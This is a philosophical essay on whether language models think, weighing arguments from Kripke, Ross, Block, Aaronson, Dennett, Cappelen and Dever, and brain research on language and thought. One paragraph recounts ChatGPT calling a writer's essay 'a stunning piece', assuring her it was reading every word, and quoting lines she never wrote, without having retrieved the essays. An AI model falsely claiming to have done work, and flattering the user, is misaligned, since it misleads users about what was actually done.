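Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which rule the machine follows, while Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, concludes that the machine doesn't add. On his account, adding means doing something that would give the correct sum for any numbers. A woman who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Ross holds that no physical process can settle every possible case in this way. He describes a function that matches addition for 10⁴⁰ years and afterwards gives results that are one too high. No machine will last long enough for its results to show which function it was computing, and Ross thinks nothing else about the machine settles it either.

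In Ross's view, machines add only "the way puppets walk". A flight simulator can train pilots even though nobody in it is flying, and he thinks a calculator can likewise do the accounts without adding.

*Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (Feser, 2017) gives the argument in three steps. All formal thinking, such as arithmetic and logic, is determinate, meaning it follows one definite rule and no other. No physical process is determinate. Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process. More recently, *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) makes a similar case that nothing can follow a rule of logic or mathematics through its physical properties alone.

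Brains are physical and finite too. Feser (2013) reports an objection by a critic, Oerter, who uses the example of Hilda, a woman who can add. Oerter says that if the argument shows that a machine doesn't add, it shows the same about Hilda. Ross would agree that it applies to Hilda's brain. But he is certain that people add, so he concludes that their thinking is more than anything their brains do.

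The alternative is to say that people only simulate addition as well. Ross thinks this would be an "astronomical" loss, because if nobody ever really reasoned by a valid rule, there would be no logic or mathematics. He also considers the claim self-defeating, because a person who denies that he adds must have specifically addition in mind, and not some rival to it.

The sceptic can challenge that last step with Kripke's original question of what makes the man's thought a thought of addition and not of quaddition. Feser replies that Kripke's argument works against sensations and mental images, but that the intellect, as Aristotle's followers understand it, is neither. But Kripke's sceptic will accept any kind of fact as an answer, and calling a thought immaterial doesn't explain how it covers sums that nobody has ever considered.

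Kripke offered a different solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. A community is entitled to say that a woman means plus by "plus" if her answers match those of its members often enough. Calculators' answers to sums match the community's more reliably than most people's do, so this solution gives no obvious reason to deny that calculators add, unless belonging to the community takes more than giving the right answers.

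Ross's argument satisfies Hauser's rule that a test must not disqualify people, but only because Ross believes that human thought is not wholly physical. Someone who thinks that brains do all the thinking cannot use his argument against Cal without also ruling out human thought. This includes Searle, who held that brains produce thought as a biological process.

Ross's argument is also hard to reconcile with the mapping version of the calculator argument, according to which a machine only computes a function. If Ross is right, no machine determinately computes any function, including the next-token function.

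### From Cal to language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. Like a person's past sums, a model's training examples are finite in number and fit more than one rule. In one experiment, the researchers gave models a procedure for adding two numbers: add the last digits and any carry, write down the result digit, remove the last digits and repeat. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of sums right with five-digit numbers but 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums had every step correct.

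These were older open models, so the figures show little about what the best current systems can do. It is also unclear how much such errors show about rule-following. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) points out that nobody asks nine-year-olds to multiply six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones, and that adults also make mistakes with long numbers. Teachers check whether a child is using the right method, and they can excuse a slip. An exam for a child and a factory test for a chip both give people a practical reason to rely on the results, though neither refutes Kripke's sceptic. Researchers can study how a model adds two numbers by examining its internal workings directly.

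Of the four objections that Hauser considered, unity weakens most when the subject changes from Cal to a language model. A model can explain what addition is, make up a problem and say what the answer means, all of which Rapaport said Cal couldn't do. Barman and colleagues tested some of these connections. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to find the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and apply it to a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Across 214 such pairs of problems, Qwen3-32B got 86.9 per cent of the second problems right in this way, close to the 91.6 per cent it got when solving them directly. When the researchers extended the range of the numbers, its score with this method fell to 43.5 per cent. Unlike Cal, then, this model could often state a rule that it couldn't reliably carry out.

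Dretske's version of the objection from intentionality is somewhat weaker for a language model than for a calculator, since many models take in pictures as well as text. Searle's version is just as strong, because he regards pictures as more symbols.

One objection about autonomy is that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. This fits a trained model badly, for the same reason that Lovelace's remark does. Another is that machines have no free will, and nothing about training answers that objection.

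The objection that Cal doesn't think because it isn't conscious is at least as strong when applied to a language model, because a model's claims to have feelings, like LaMDA's, are weak evidence that it has any.

If thinking means having most of the mental abilities that people have, calculators obviously don't think, because they can do only one thing. But that isn't true of language models. If having one mental ability is enough, critics have to explain why adding isn't a mental ability or why calculators don't add. Searle, Dretske and Ross each offer an explanation, but all three explanations are at least as controversial as the claim that language models don't think.

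## Whether a mathematical description rules out thought

The mapping version of the calculator argument starts from the undisputed fact that a trained network computes a function from texts to probabilities, and concludes that the network does nothing else. It does not depend on a theory of meaning or a view about consciousness.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, describe the "just an X" fallacy, which is to infer that something is just an X because it is an X. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody would infer that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh is plant pigment suspended in oil, but it is also an artistic treasure. Calling a model "autocomplete on steroids" may be correct, but that alone gives no reason to think the description is complete. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* similarly criticizes what it calls "Justaism",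 which dismisses models without specifying which critical capacity they lack.

A careful critic can add the premise that token prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed the conclusion. This reply seems too quick, because the critic doesn't have to assume the conclusion. Both sides agree about which texts a model produces, and the critic can claim, rightly or wrongly, that token prediction explains those texts without first deciding whether producing them involves understanding.

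### The redescription fallacy

In its most exact form, the redescription fallacy is the inference that a model cannot reason because its developers pretrained it to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner argue that anyone who draws this inference ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and wrongly treats the training objective as a complete account of what the resulting system does.

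Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, develop the point about later training. They argue that a thing's function, meaning what it is for rather than a mathematical function, can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and apparently never changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh because developers went on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

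But WD-40 does lubricate, whatever it is for. If a thing's purpose doesn't determine what it can do, then optimising a model to give advice doesn't show that it thinks about the advice. Equally, a model with only pretraining might be "just" a next-token predictor in this sense and still be able to reason. So the second mistake matters more than the first.

Students who practise only to pass a driving test share an objective, but some may learn to drive while others learn to drive only the test route. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that predicting the next token is an unusually broad objective. For example, predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but nothing about the objective prevents it from doing so. Millière and Buckner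 caution that a model's abilities can often be traced to its training data, and that plausible chess moves are less impressive from a model that has seen thousands of recorded games.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that "just next-token prediction" explains too little. Suppose one model has learned about baseball and another about baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first answers questions about 1970s pitchers well and questions about whisking eggs badly. They compare their opponents to biologists who tried to explain evolution by genes alone and overlooked how whole genomes and organisms are organised. In a language model, the larger organisation is a network of learned associations among tokens, which lets the model assemble sentences that answer the question.

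This is a good reason to describe models at more than one level. Someone who holds the statistical version of the calculator argument can accept it, because they already think a model has a network of associations among tokens. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber deliberately leave open whether models grasp what the tokens mean.

### One function and several ways to compute it

In mathematics, a function pairs inputs with outputs but doesn't include a method for getting from one to the other. Suppose a teacher asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One pupil adds them one at a time. Another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. A third has seen the question before and remembers the answer. All three say 5,050. The first two would also agree if the teacher replaced 100 with any other whole number, but only the second has used the pattern in the numbers.

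The premise that a function completely describes a language model is therefore ambiguous. The next-token function gives the probability of each possible next token after any given text. It doesn't describe how the network computes those probabilities, and most people who ask whether a system thinks want to know that.

A critic can reply that engineers know the method too, since they can list every multiplication. But someone could have a complete list of the second pupil's pen strokes and not notice that the pupil had used a shortcut. Experiments on a language model's internal workings are needed to determine whether its multiplications also amount to something worth calling reasoning.

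In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued for psychologism, which he defined as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them is intelligent.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's example, which philosophers now call Blockhead, is a machine that stores every possible exchange up to some length. When a person types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. If its programmers have chosen the lines well, it converses as sensibly as a person. Block concluded that it isn't intelligent, because it only searches a list.

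A language model can't work like this, though the critic would have a strong case if it did. A lookup table needs a row for every possible prompt. A model's vocabulary is typically on the order of 100,000 tokens, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), so each extra token in the prompt multiplies the number of rows by 100,000. The last column below compares the number of rows with the number of parameters in a large model that has a trillion (10¹²) of them.

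| Tokens in the prompt | Rows in the table | Rows per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁸ |

For prompts of three tokens, the table already has more rows than the model has parameters. For prompts of twenty tokens, about the length of a short sentence, it has far more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). Most of those rows would be gibberish and could be left out. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, twenty-token prompts would need 10²⁰ rows, or a hundred million for each parameter, and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens.

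Millière and Buckner reach the same conclusion from experiments. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A model must therefore be using regularities that let a few numbers replace a great many rows in a table.

This doesn't yet separate a language model from a calculator. An eight-digit calculator can add 10¹⁶ different pairs of numbers with a chip of several thousand transistors, so it isn't a Blockhead either. So few transistors are enough because column-by-column addition is a compact procedure. The two machines might differ in the kind of regularity each exploits, but we can't determine that from the size of the equivalent lookup table.

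Millière and Buckner also describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that models don't look answers up but holds that they only interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases only when these are close to familiar examples. The sceptic can cite evidence that superficial changes to a task's wording sometimes make a model perform far worse.

### Why size might matter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that Blockhead's size is more than the practical difficulty philosophers often take it to be. He draws an analogy with the creationist's complaint that evolution is like a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Given enough tornadoes, one would eventually succeed, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps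 that grows far more slowly. This difference in growth rates matters, and calling both processes "possible in principle" hides it.

Complexity theorists distinguish polynomial growth, in which the resources needed rise as a fixed power of a problem's size, from exponential growth, in which each unit increase in size multiplies them by a fixed factor. Going from 20 tokens to 40 squares the number of rows in the lookup table, from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰. A language model's attention step compares tokens in pairs, so the same change raises the number of comparisons from about 400 to about 1,600.

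Aaronson first uses the lookup table against people who think that no computer could ever pass Turing's test. People judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which he generously puts at 10²⁰ bits. A table could therefore list every possible history of a conversation with a particular person, together with what that person would do next. The table would be absurdly large but finite, so a computer could in principle follow it. Skeptics therefore cannot claim that passing the test is impossible, only that every program able to pass must be astronomically inefficient. Aaronson thinks there is little hope of proving that with current mathematics.

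He then turns to several critics' reply to Searle. They grant that a giant lookup table would understand nothing, but say this is irrelevant because no such table could exist. If a compact and efficient program passed the test, they argue, explaining its compactness would require supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning, and the other things people expect to find in a mind.

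Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. If it is right, two programs with exactly the same inputs and outputs could differ in whether they are sentient because only one of them is efficient. It seems odd that being small should give a program a mind. A more cautious reading is that a program's small size is evidence of how it is organised, and that whether it has a mind depends on this organisation. On this reading, the argument is an inference to the best explanation. The calculator is a reason not to draw that inference too quickly, since a compact adder doesn't need any abstract concepts.

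Efficiency may be more closely connected with knowing. Aaronson suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having an internal procedure for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time. People can easily confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but most would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the same fact answers both questions. On this account, a language model may well know Spanish, and a calculator knows how to add. Hauser would welcome the conclusion about calculators, but Searle would not.

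*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) is more dismissive of lookup tables, which use memory to minimize computing and inferring. The paper holds that code which mostly computes, without solving anything, is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

Block replied to objections about his machine's size by saying that it needs only to be logically possible. He was attacking a proposed definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. That is fair, but it limits how much Blockhead supports the calculator argument. Blockhead shows that sensible conversation doesn't logically guarantee thought, which leaves open whether the machines people have built think.

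In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes even the refutation of the definition. He agrees that Blockhead isn't intelligent but thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, without any appeal to its inner processes. Blockhead is like a man reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him, because it gives only the answers its programmers gave it in advance. The comparison fits a language model less well, since nobody composed the model's answers to most of the questions it receives.

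### Brains also turn inputs into outputs

The table in Aaronson's argument described a person. For any conversation history, there is some action the person would take next, so a function from histories to actions describes a person as fully as the next-token function describes a model. Since people think, having such a description does not rule out thought.

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar makes the comparison in terms of anatomy. Sensory neurons bring signals into the brain, motor neurons send signals out, and Pelczar calls everything between them internal wiring. In the thought experiment, surgeons remove a man's brain and connect his body by radio to a computer running an enormous Excel workbook. At each moment, the computer finds the body's current sensory state in the first column of a sheet, sends the muscles the signal in the second column, and opens the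 sheet listed in the third. If the sheets are correct, the body behaves exactly as it would have with its brain.

Most functionalists say that such a body could lack a mind because its wiring is wrong. Pelczar defends the opposite view about cognition, that systems with the same inputs and outputs at the surface of the brain have the same cognitive properties, whatever lies in between. On this view, a mind's cognitive properties consist in the right kind of function, so the fact that a model computes a function doesn't count against the claim that it thinks. The obvious drawback is that the view also implies that the workbook thinks.

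Aaronson's function takes the whole history of a conversation as its input, so it covers whatever the person has learned along the way. This answers the objection that a person changes with experience while a trained network always computes the same function. Other differences between brains and models, such as bodies, feelings and living cells, may matter. But an argument based on one of them depends on that particular difference, not on the fact that a model computes a function.

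A better answer from critics is that the comparison proves very little. Stomachs and hurricanes also turn inputs into outputs, as Searle said of information processing. If the same kind of description fits people, models, calculators and stomachs, it can't be used to tell which of them think. This reasoning seems correct, and it defeats the mapping version of the calculator argument, but it gives no reason to believe that language models think. People who hold, like Ross, that human thought is more than anything the brain does will reject the comparison altogether.

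### Explaining the behaviour without a mind

A debunking argument explains a model's seemingly thoughtful behaviour without appealing to thought. *Deflating Deflationism* sets two conditions that such an argument must meet. The debunking explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting it means giving up the other, and it must be the better of the two.

Explanations at different levels are often compatible. A woman reaches for a glass because she is thirsty, and also because certain neurons fired. Most people accept both explanations, so anyone who argues that a language model can't think because "it's only matrix multiplication" has to explain why the two levels exclude each other in a machine but not in her. Some philosophers think they do exclude each other in people, because if the neurons are enough to move her arm, her thirst plays no part in causing the movement. That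 position is consistent, but it implies that people never do things because they want to.

The second condition is about which explanation is better. The debunker's explanation is simpler because it mentions no mental states, but simplicity decides the matter only if everything else is equal. In a standard test of whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. If a model takes the test, matrix multiplication explains the correct answer, "in the basket", and the wrong answer, "in the box", equally well. The hypothesis that the model can represent false beliefs predicts that the model will pass other tests of the same ability, so the hypothesis could turn out to be wrong.

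A critic can hypothesize that the model has matched the surface of a familiar puzzle, which predicts that it will fail if somebody changes the details. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this is a serious rival. But they argue that it doesn't follow from facts about matrices or tokens, which are compatible with both hypotheses, so the critic has to test it.

They also urge caution about such tests. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the difficulty is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died. Many people make a similar mistake when they answer "two" to the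 question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark.

These parallels with human error weaken arguments from isolated errors. But a defender could also use them to excuse almost any mistake a model makes, because some human bias will nearly always resemble it. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would count against a model, but they give no rule for how bad the pattern has to be.

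They think debunking works in at least one case, a model's talk of having feelings, because its training on human writing plausibly explains that talk. For beliefs and desires, they defend what they call modest inflationism. On some undemanding accounts of belief, such as Fodor's, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role. If a model has states like that, people may say it has beliefs, provided they make clear that they mean it in this undemanding sense.

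The lean account may be false. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that human belief might involve more than Fodor's conditions, in which case a model could meet those conditions without believing anything in the ordinary sense. They answer that the lean state would still be a real kind of mental state, simpler than human belief. A critic will ask what makes the state mental if it lacks whatever else the richer account requires. For a lean belief about eggs, the answer would presumably depend on what other reasoning about eggs the state makes possible.

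### Reading thoughts from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a less demanding view of belief. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer opponent to protect its queen. Like other interpretationists, Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour.

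A mathematical description of a language model does leave something out, because a mental description picks out a real pattern that can't be seen in the arithmetic. A clerk computing the next-token function by hand would need thousands of years to produce one token, but somebody who assumes that the model knows how many eggs fit in a box can predict in a second what it will say when asked.

The usual objection is that this view attributes thought to too many things. Chess computers would have beliefs, and perhaps thermostats would too. A defender can reply that treating a thermostat as an agent gains nothing, because "it switches on below 18 degrees" predicts just as much, while no such short rule exists for a chess program or a language model. That is a reasonable place to draw a line. Blockhead is a harder case, because treating it as an agent would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts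 a person's. A defender can either accept that Blockhead has beliefs or add a condition about internal processes, in which case behaviour alone is no longer enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds such a condition, requiring internal representations as well as stable dispositions to act. It finds good evidence that language models have such representations but leaves open whether they have the dispositions.

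Cappelen and Dever go much further than Dennett's strategy requires, though they leave consciousness aside. They argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, and they begin from what they regard as a plain observation. Asked for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. From there they work outwards:

- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things also believes them.
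- Answering is an action, and actions come from intentions, which involve goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They insist that each step is a matter of evidence, not definition, so Blockhead doesn't worry them. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could conceivably be innocent. They also deny that people are speaking loosely when they say that ChatGPT told them something. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if challenged, but someone who says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the route.

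The argument relies on people being very good at detecting minds. Cappelen and Dever would put their success rate at well over 99 per cent. But people earned that record in a world where everything that talked fluently was human, so it is weak evidence of how well they will judge a machine trained on human talk. Cappelen and Dever reply that people readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But authors decide what minds their fictional creatures have, so nobody can be wrong about them in the relevant way.

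One of Cappelen and Dever's own observations, that ChatGPT will read over a user's work if asked to edit it, is also less secure than it looks. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić (2026) recount in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that it called the first one "a stunning piece", assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. It hadn't retrieved the essays. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people also pretend to have read things, and that Guinzburg soon noticed. But she noticed by comparing the replies with her essays, and the conversation alone would have suggested to an observer that ChatGPT was doing some reading.

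Stone and Stojnić also reject the claim that correct answers require a mind. Like Green, they think a model's words can have their ordinary meaning even if the model understands nothing, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true when Claude prints it, whether or not Claude believes anything. Cappelen and Dever object that without knowledge, a long run of correct answers would look like an unexplained fluke. But an atlas is reliable without knowing any geography, because the people who made it checked it, and developers likewise train models towards correct answers. Cappelen and Dever can respond that training is how a model comes to know things, as schooling is for a child, and that a model, unlike an atlas, can use the location of Madrid to plan a weekend there.

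## Whether people think in language

The strong form of the expression view holds that all thought needs language. If so, people who lose their language should also lose the ability to think. Neuroscientists have tested this with brain scans and studies of stroke patients. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review two decades of this work. They conclude that people can do every kind of thinking tested so far without language, and that language serves mainly to communicate thoughts. According to *Language may indeed influence thought*, the view that there is no thought without language still has defenders in philosophy but few in psychology.

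### What the language network does

Researchers find the parts of a person's brain that process language by having the person read sentences in a scanner, and then lists of invented words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which indicates how active the tissue is. As *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI* explains, researchers match the invented words to the sentences in syllable count and ease of pronunciation, so both tasks involve seeing, attending and remembering, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more to sentences make up the language network, which is mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to spoken, written and signed language, and is active when people produce sentences as well as when they understand them. If people think with words and grammar, this network should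 be active while they think.

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, examined Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech. Forty adults did the reading task, and 13 to 16 of them did each of six other tasks in an easier and a harder version. For four of the six, the table gives the extra response to the harder version, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. For comparison, the language regions' response to sentences exceeded their response to invented words by 0.35 in the front part of Broca's area and 0.32 in the back part.

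| What made the task harder | Language region, front | Language region, back | Neighbouring region, front | Neighbouring region, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding larger numbers | −0.02 | −0.004 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Remembering more locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Remembering more digits | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Ignoring a conflicting word (the Stroop task) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

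When people added larger numbers, activity rose in the neighbouring tissue but showed no detectable change in the language regions. That tissue belongs to the multiple demand network, which also responds to logic problems and computer code. Reasoning about what other people believe engages another set of areas, the theory of mind network.

One exception is that the back language region responded when people had to remember more digits or ignore a conflicting word. This may be due to inner speech, since both tasks involve words and people often remember digits by silently repeating them. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* also mentions one language-responsive region in the left frontal lobe that didn't fit the pattern for arithmetic and similar tasks.

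Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention that some neuroscientists think this research relies too heavily on brain scans, and others question whether language can be separated from its uses at all. Scans can mislead because a brain area can be active during a task without being needed for it, which is why evidence from patients with brain damage matters so much here. For instance, the language network responds somewhat to pictures of events, but people with severe damage to it can still judge what is happening in such pictures.

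### Reasoning after a stroke

Aphasia is a language impairment usually caused by a stroke. Global aphasia leaves a person with little more than a few words. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, report that people with severe aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complex social situations.

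*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known cases, three men whose strokes or other brain damage had left them with severe grammatical difficulties. They did as well as healthy people on a range of numerical tasks, although other researchers had claimed that exact calculation draws on vocabulary and grammar. In earlier work, Varley and Michael Siegal tested a patient who had lost the use of grammar. They showed him a familiar container with something unexpected inside, and he easily understood that a person who didn't know about the switch would expect the usual contents.

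Most patients fare worse with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that roughly 30 per cent of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, and that earlier studies consistently found the worst trouble in people with global aphasia. These findings don't establish the strong form of the expression view. A stroke that destroys language areas often damages nearby areas too, so patients who lose both abilities may have lost two separate systems. One patient who calculates normally with almost no language is enough to show that calculating doesn't require language.

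Some parts of arithmetic may still depend on words. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with aphasia and poor verbal memory who was very bad at recalling number facts but excellent at deriving them from other facts, as someone might work out 6 × 7 by adding 6 to 6 × 6.

Language can also survive when other abilities fail. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, can keep speaking while losing knowledge such as the fact that pumpkins are typically orange. Other patients reason badly after brain damage but seem to have full command of their language. So grammatical fluency is not enough for good reasoning. This is a problem for the argument that anyone who uses sentences competently has thoughts, if "competently" means only "grammatically". Sellars's standard was higher and included drawing the right conclusions, so a patient who no longer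 knows what colour pumpkins are will fail part of his test.

### Childhood and inner speech

The men in Varley's study had learned arithmetic before they lost their language. As the British Psychological Society pointed out, their cases don't show whether anyone could learn mathematics without language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar objection to Mahowald and colleagues, and adds that language may influence many kinds of thinking that nobody tests in people with aphasia.

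Deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language may spend years with little or no language, so they come close to providing a test of whether people need language to think. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and work out chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. The delay may occur because the children lack a medium to think in, or because they know less, since nobody has been able to tell them things. It is hard to tell these explanations apart, and Rothschild's comparison of AI systems trained with and without language has the same difficulty.

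Other findings suggest that words help people learn. Babies pick up new categories more easily when adults name them, and among adults, knowing number words predicts the ability to represent exact numbers. Vygotsky therefore seems to have been right to look at childhood, even if language and reasoning are largely separate in the adult brain.

Researchers can also interfere with inner speech, for example by having people repeat words while they do something else. In 2009 the psychologist Gary Lupyan reported that such interference impaired some kinds of categorisation. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that some such effects can't be clearly traced to the language network, and they cite later work in which sorting objects into categories didn't engage that network. Repeating words also takes attention, which could itself impair performance. Even if blocking inner speech makes people worse at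 a task, that shows only that inner speech helps, not that the task requires it.

People also differ widely in how much inner speech they report, from an almost constant voice to hardly any. Yet people at both extremes plan holidays and work out what to cook. If their reports are accurate, ordinary thinking doesn't require an inner voice. But people may describe their own minds inaccurately, and someone could use words in thinking without seeming to hear them.

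### What is left of the expression view

This evidence rules out the strong form, unless its defenders deny that a man playing chess is thinking. It leaves mostly untouched the weak form, on which people complete only some of their thoughts by putting them into words. Sums and chess are poor tests of the weak form, because people have numerals and boards to work with and a clear idea of what would count as an answer. The weak form is more plausible for cases like a woman who discovers what is really bothering her while redrafting a complaint about a refund. Nobody in these studies was doing anything like that. A person with severe aphasia might be unable to form such a thought, or might form it and be unable to tell anyone, and it is hard to see how an experimenter would find out which.

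This may make the weak form too easy to defend. Fedorenko and colleagues ask anyone who thinks that language is necessary for certain kinds of thought to say which kinds, and ideally to propose a task that involves them. They say that brain research has not supported the specific proposals made so far. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. But his arguments come from aesthetics and linguistic theory, and they don't include the kind of task that Fedorenko and colleagues ask for.

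Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features one would expect of a code for communication. In "Lana ate five apples", "five" belongs with "apples", and listeners find a sentence easier when related words are close together. Across 37 languages, such words are closer than they would be if the word order were random. Ambiguity is further evidence for their view. People's thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them, but ambiguous words are useful in conversation because speakers can reuse short words and listeners can infer the intended meaning. This is good evidence about what shaped language but weaker evidence about how people use it now, since something shaped for one purpose can serve another. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that the two hypotheses are compatible.

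### Two kinds of competence in a language model

Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues apply the human findings to AI. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, getting the form of a language right, from functional linguistic competence, using language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", even though "bedroom" is closer to the verb. It also covers oddities, such as that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people.

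In people, the language network handles the first kind of competence, and the second depends heavily on other networks. Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to describe two mistakes. One is to assume that a system good at language must be good at thinking. The other is to assume that a system bad at thinking must be a bad model of language.

They found that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English but were patchy in functional competence. Their examples are now out of date. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three-digit ones, whereas current models solve competition mathematics problems. The distinction between formal and functional competence doesn't depend on those scores. Mahowald and colleagues also wrote that a system trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because people put so much of their knowledge and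 reasoning into words.

### Riley's argument

Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, drew a much stronger conclusion in his 2025 essay "Large Language Mistake". He argued that human thinking is largely independent of language, and that we therefore have little reason to expect better models of language to produce an intelligence equal to ours. He wrote that language models are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language", not the separate process of thinking (quoted in Landymore, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*).

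The human evidence doesn't settle whether language models can think. It concerns which parts of the brain do what, and a language model is not a copy of the brain's language network. The model learns from text, which people produce with their whole brains. When an accountant writes out a calculation, she relies heavily on her multiple demand network, and the page records the result. A trainee can learn accounting from that page, even though the hand muscles that wrote it do no accounting. Brain scans of people can't show whether a network trained to predict such pages learns to calculate or learns only what calculations look like.

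*The Larger Language Mistake*, a published reply to Riley, makes a similar point using one of his own sources. Fedorenko and colleagues say that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and the reply argues that a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. Two brain networks can be separate even though the output of one carries a lot of information about the other. That seems right, but a system that processes text may not use the information in it. The reply moves too quickly from the claim that language encodes the structure of thought to the claim that systems that process language can reason with it.

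Riley answered such critics that much human knowledge is never written down. People know how to ride a bicycle, for example, but can't fully explain it. The reply that a sufficiently detailed description would let a reader infer what riding involves is true, but inferring this isn't the same as being able to ride. A better response is that Riley's example shows a limit on what models know. People who have never ridden a bicycle also lack this knowledge, and nobody concludes that they can't think.

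He also argued that human brains are the best available standard because intelligence is a fuzzy concept. They may well be the best guide to which abilities count as intelligence, but that doesn't mean every system with those abilities must divide the work among its parts as a brain does.

Riley also argues that a person without language can still reason and fall in love, whereas a language model without language is nothing. The reply answers that a brain without neural activity is nothing either. The comparison is also uneven, because a stroke damages one part of a person's brain and leaves the rest working, while Riley imagines removing everything the model has. A fairer test would be to disable whatever parts of a model handle grammar and see whether it can still reason.

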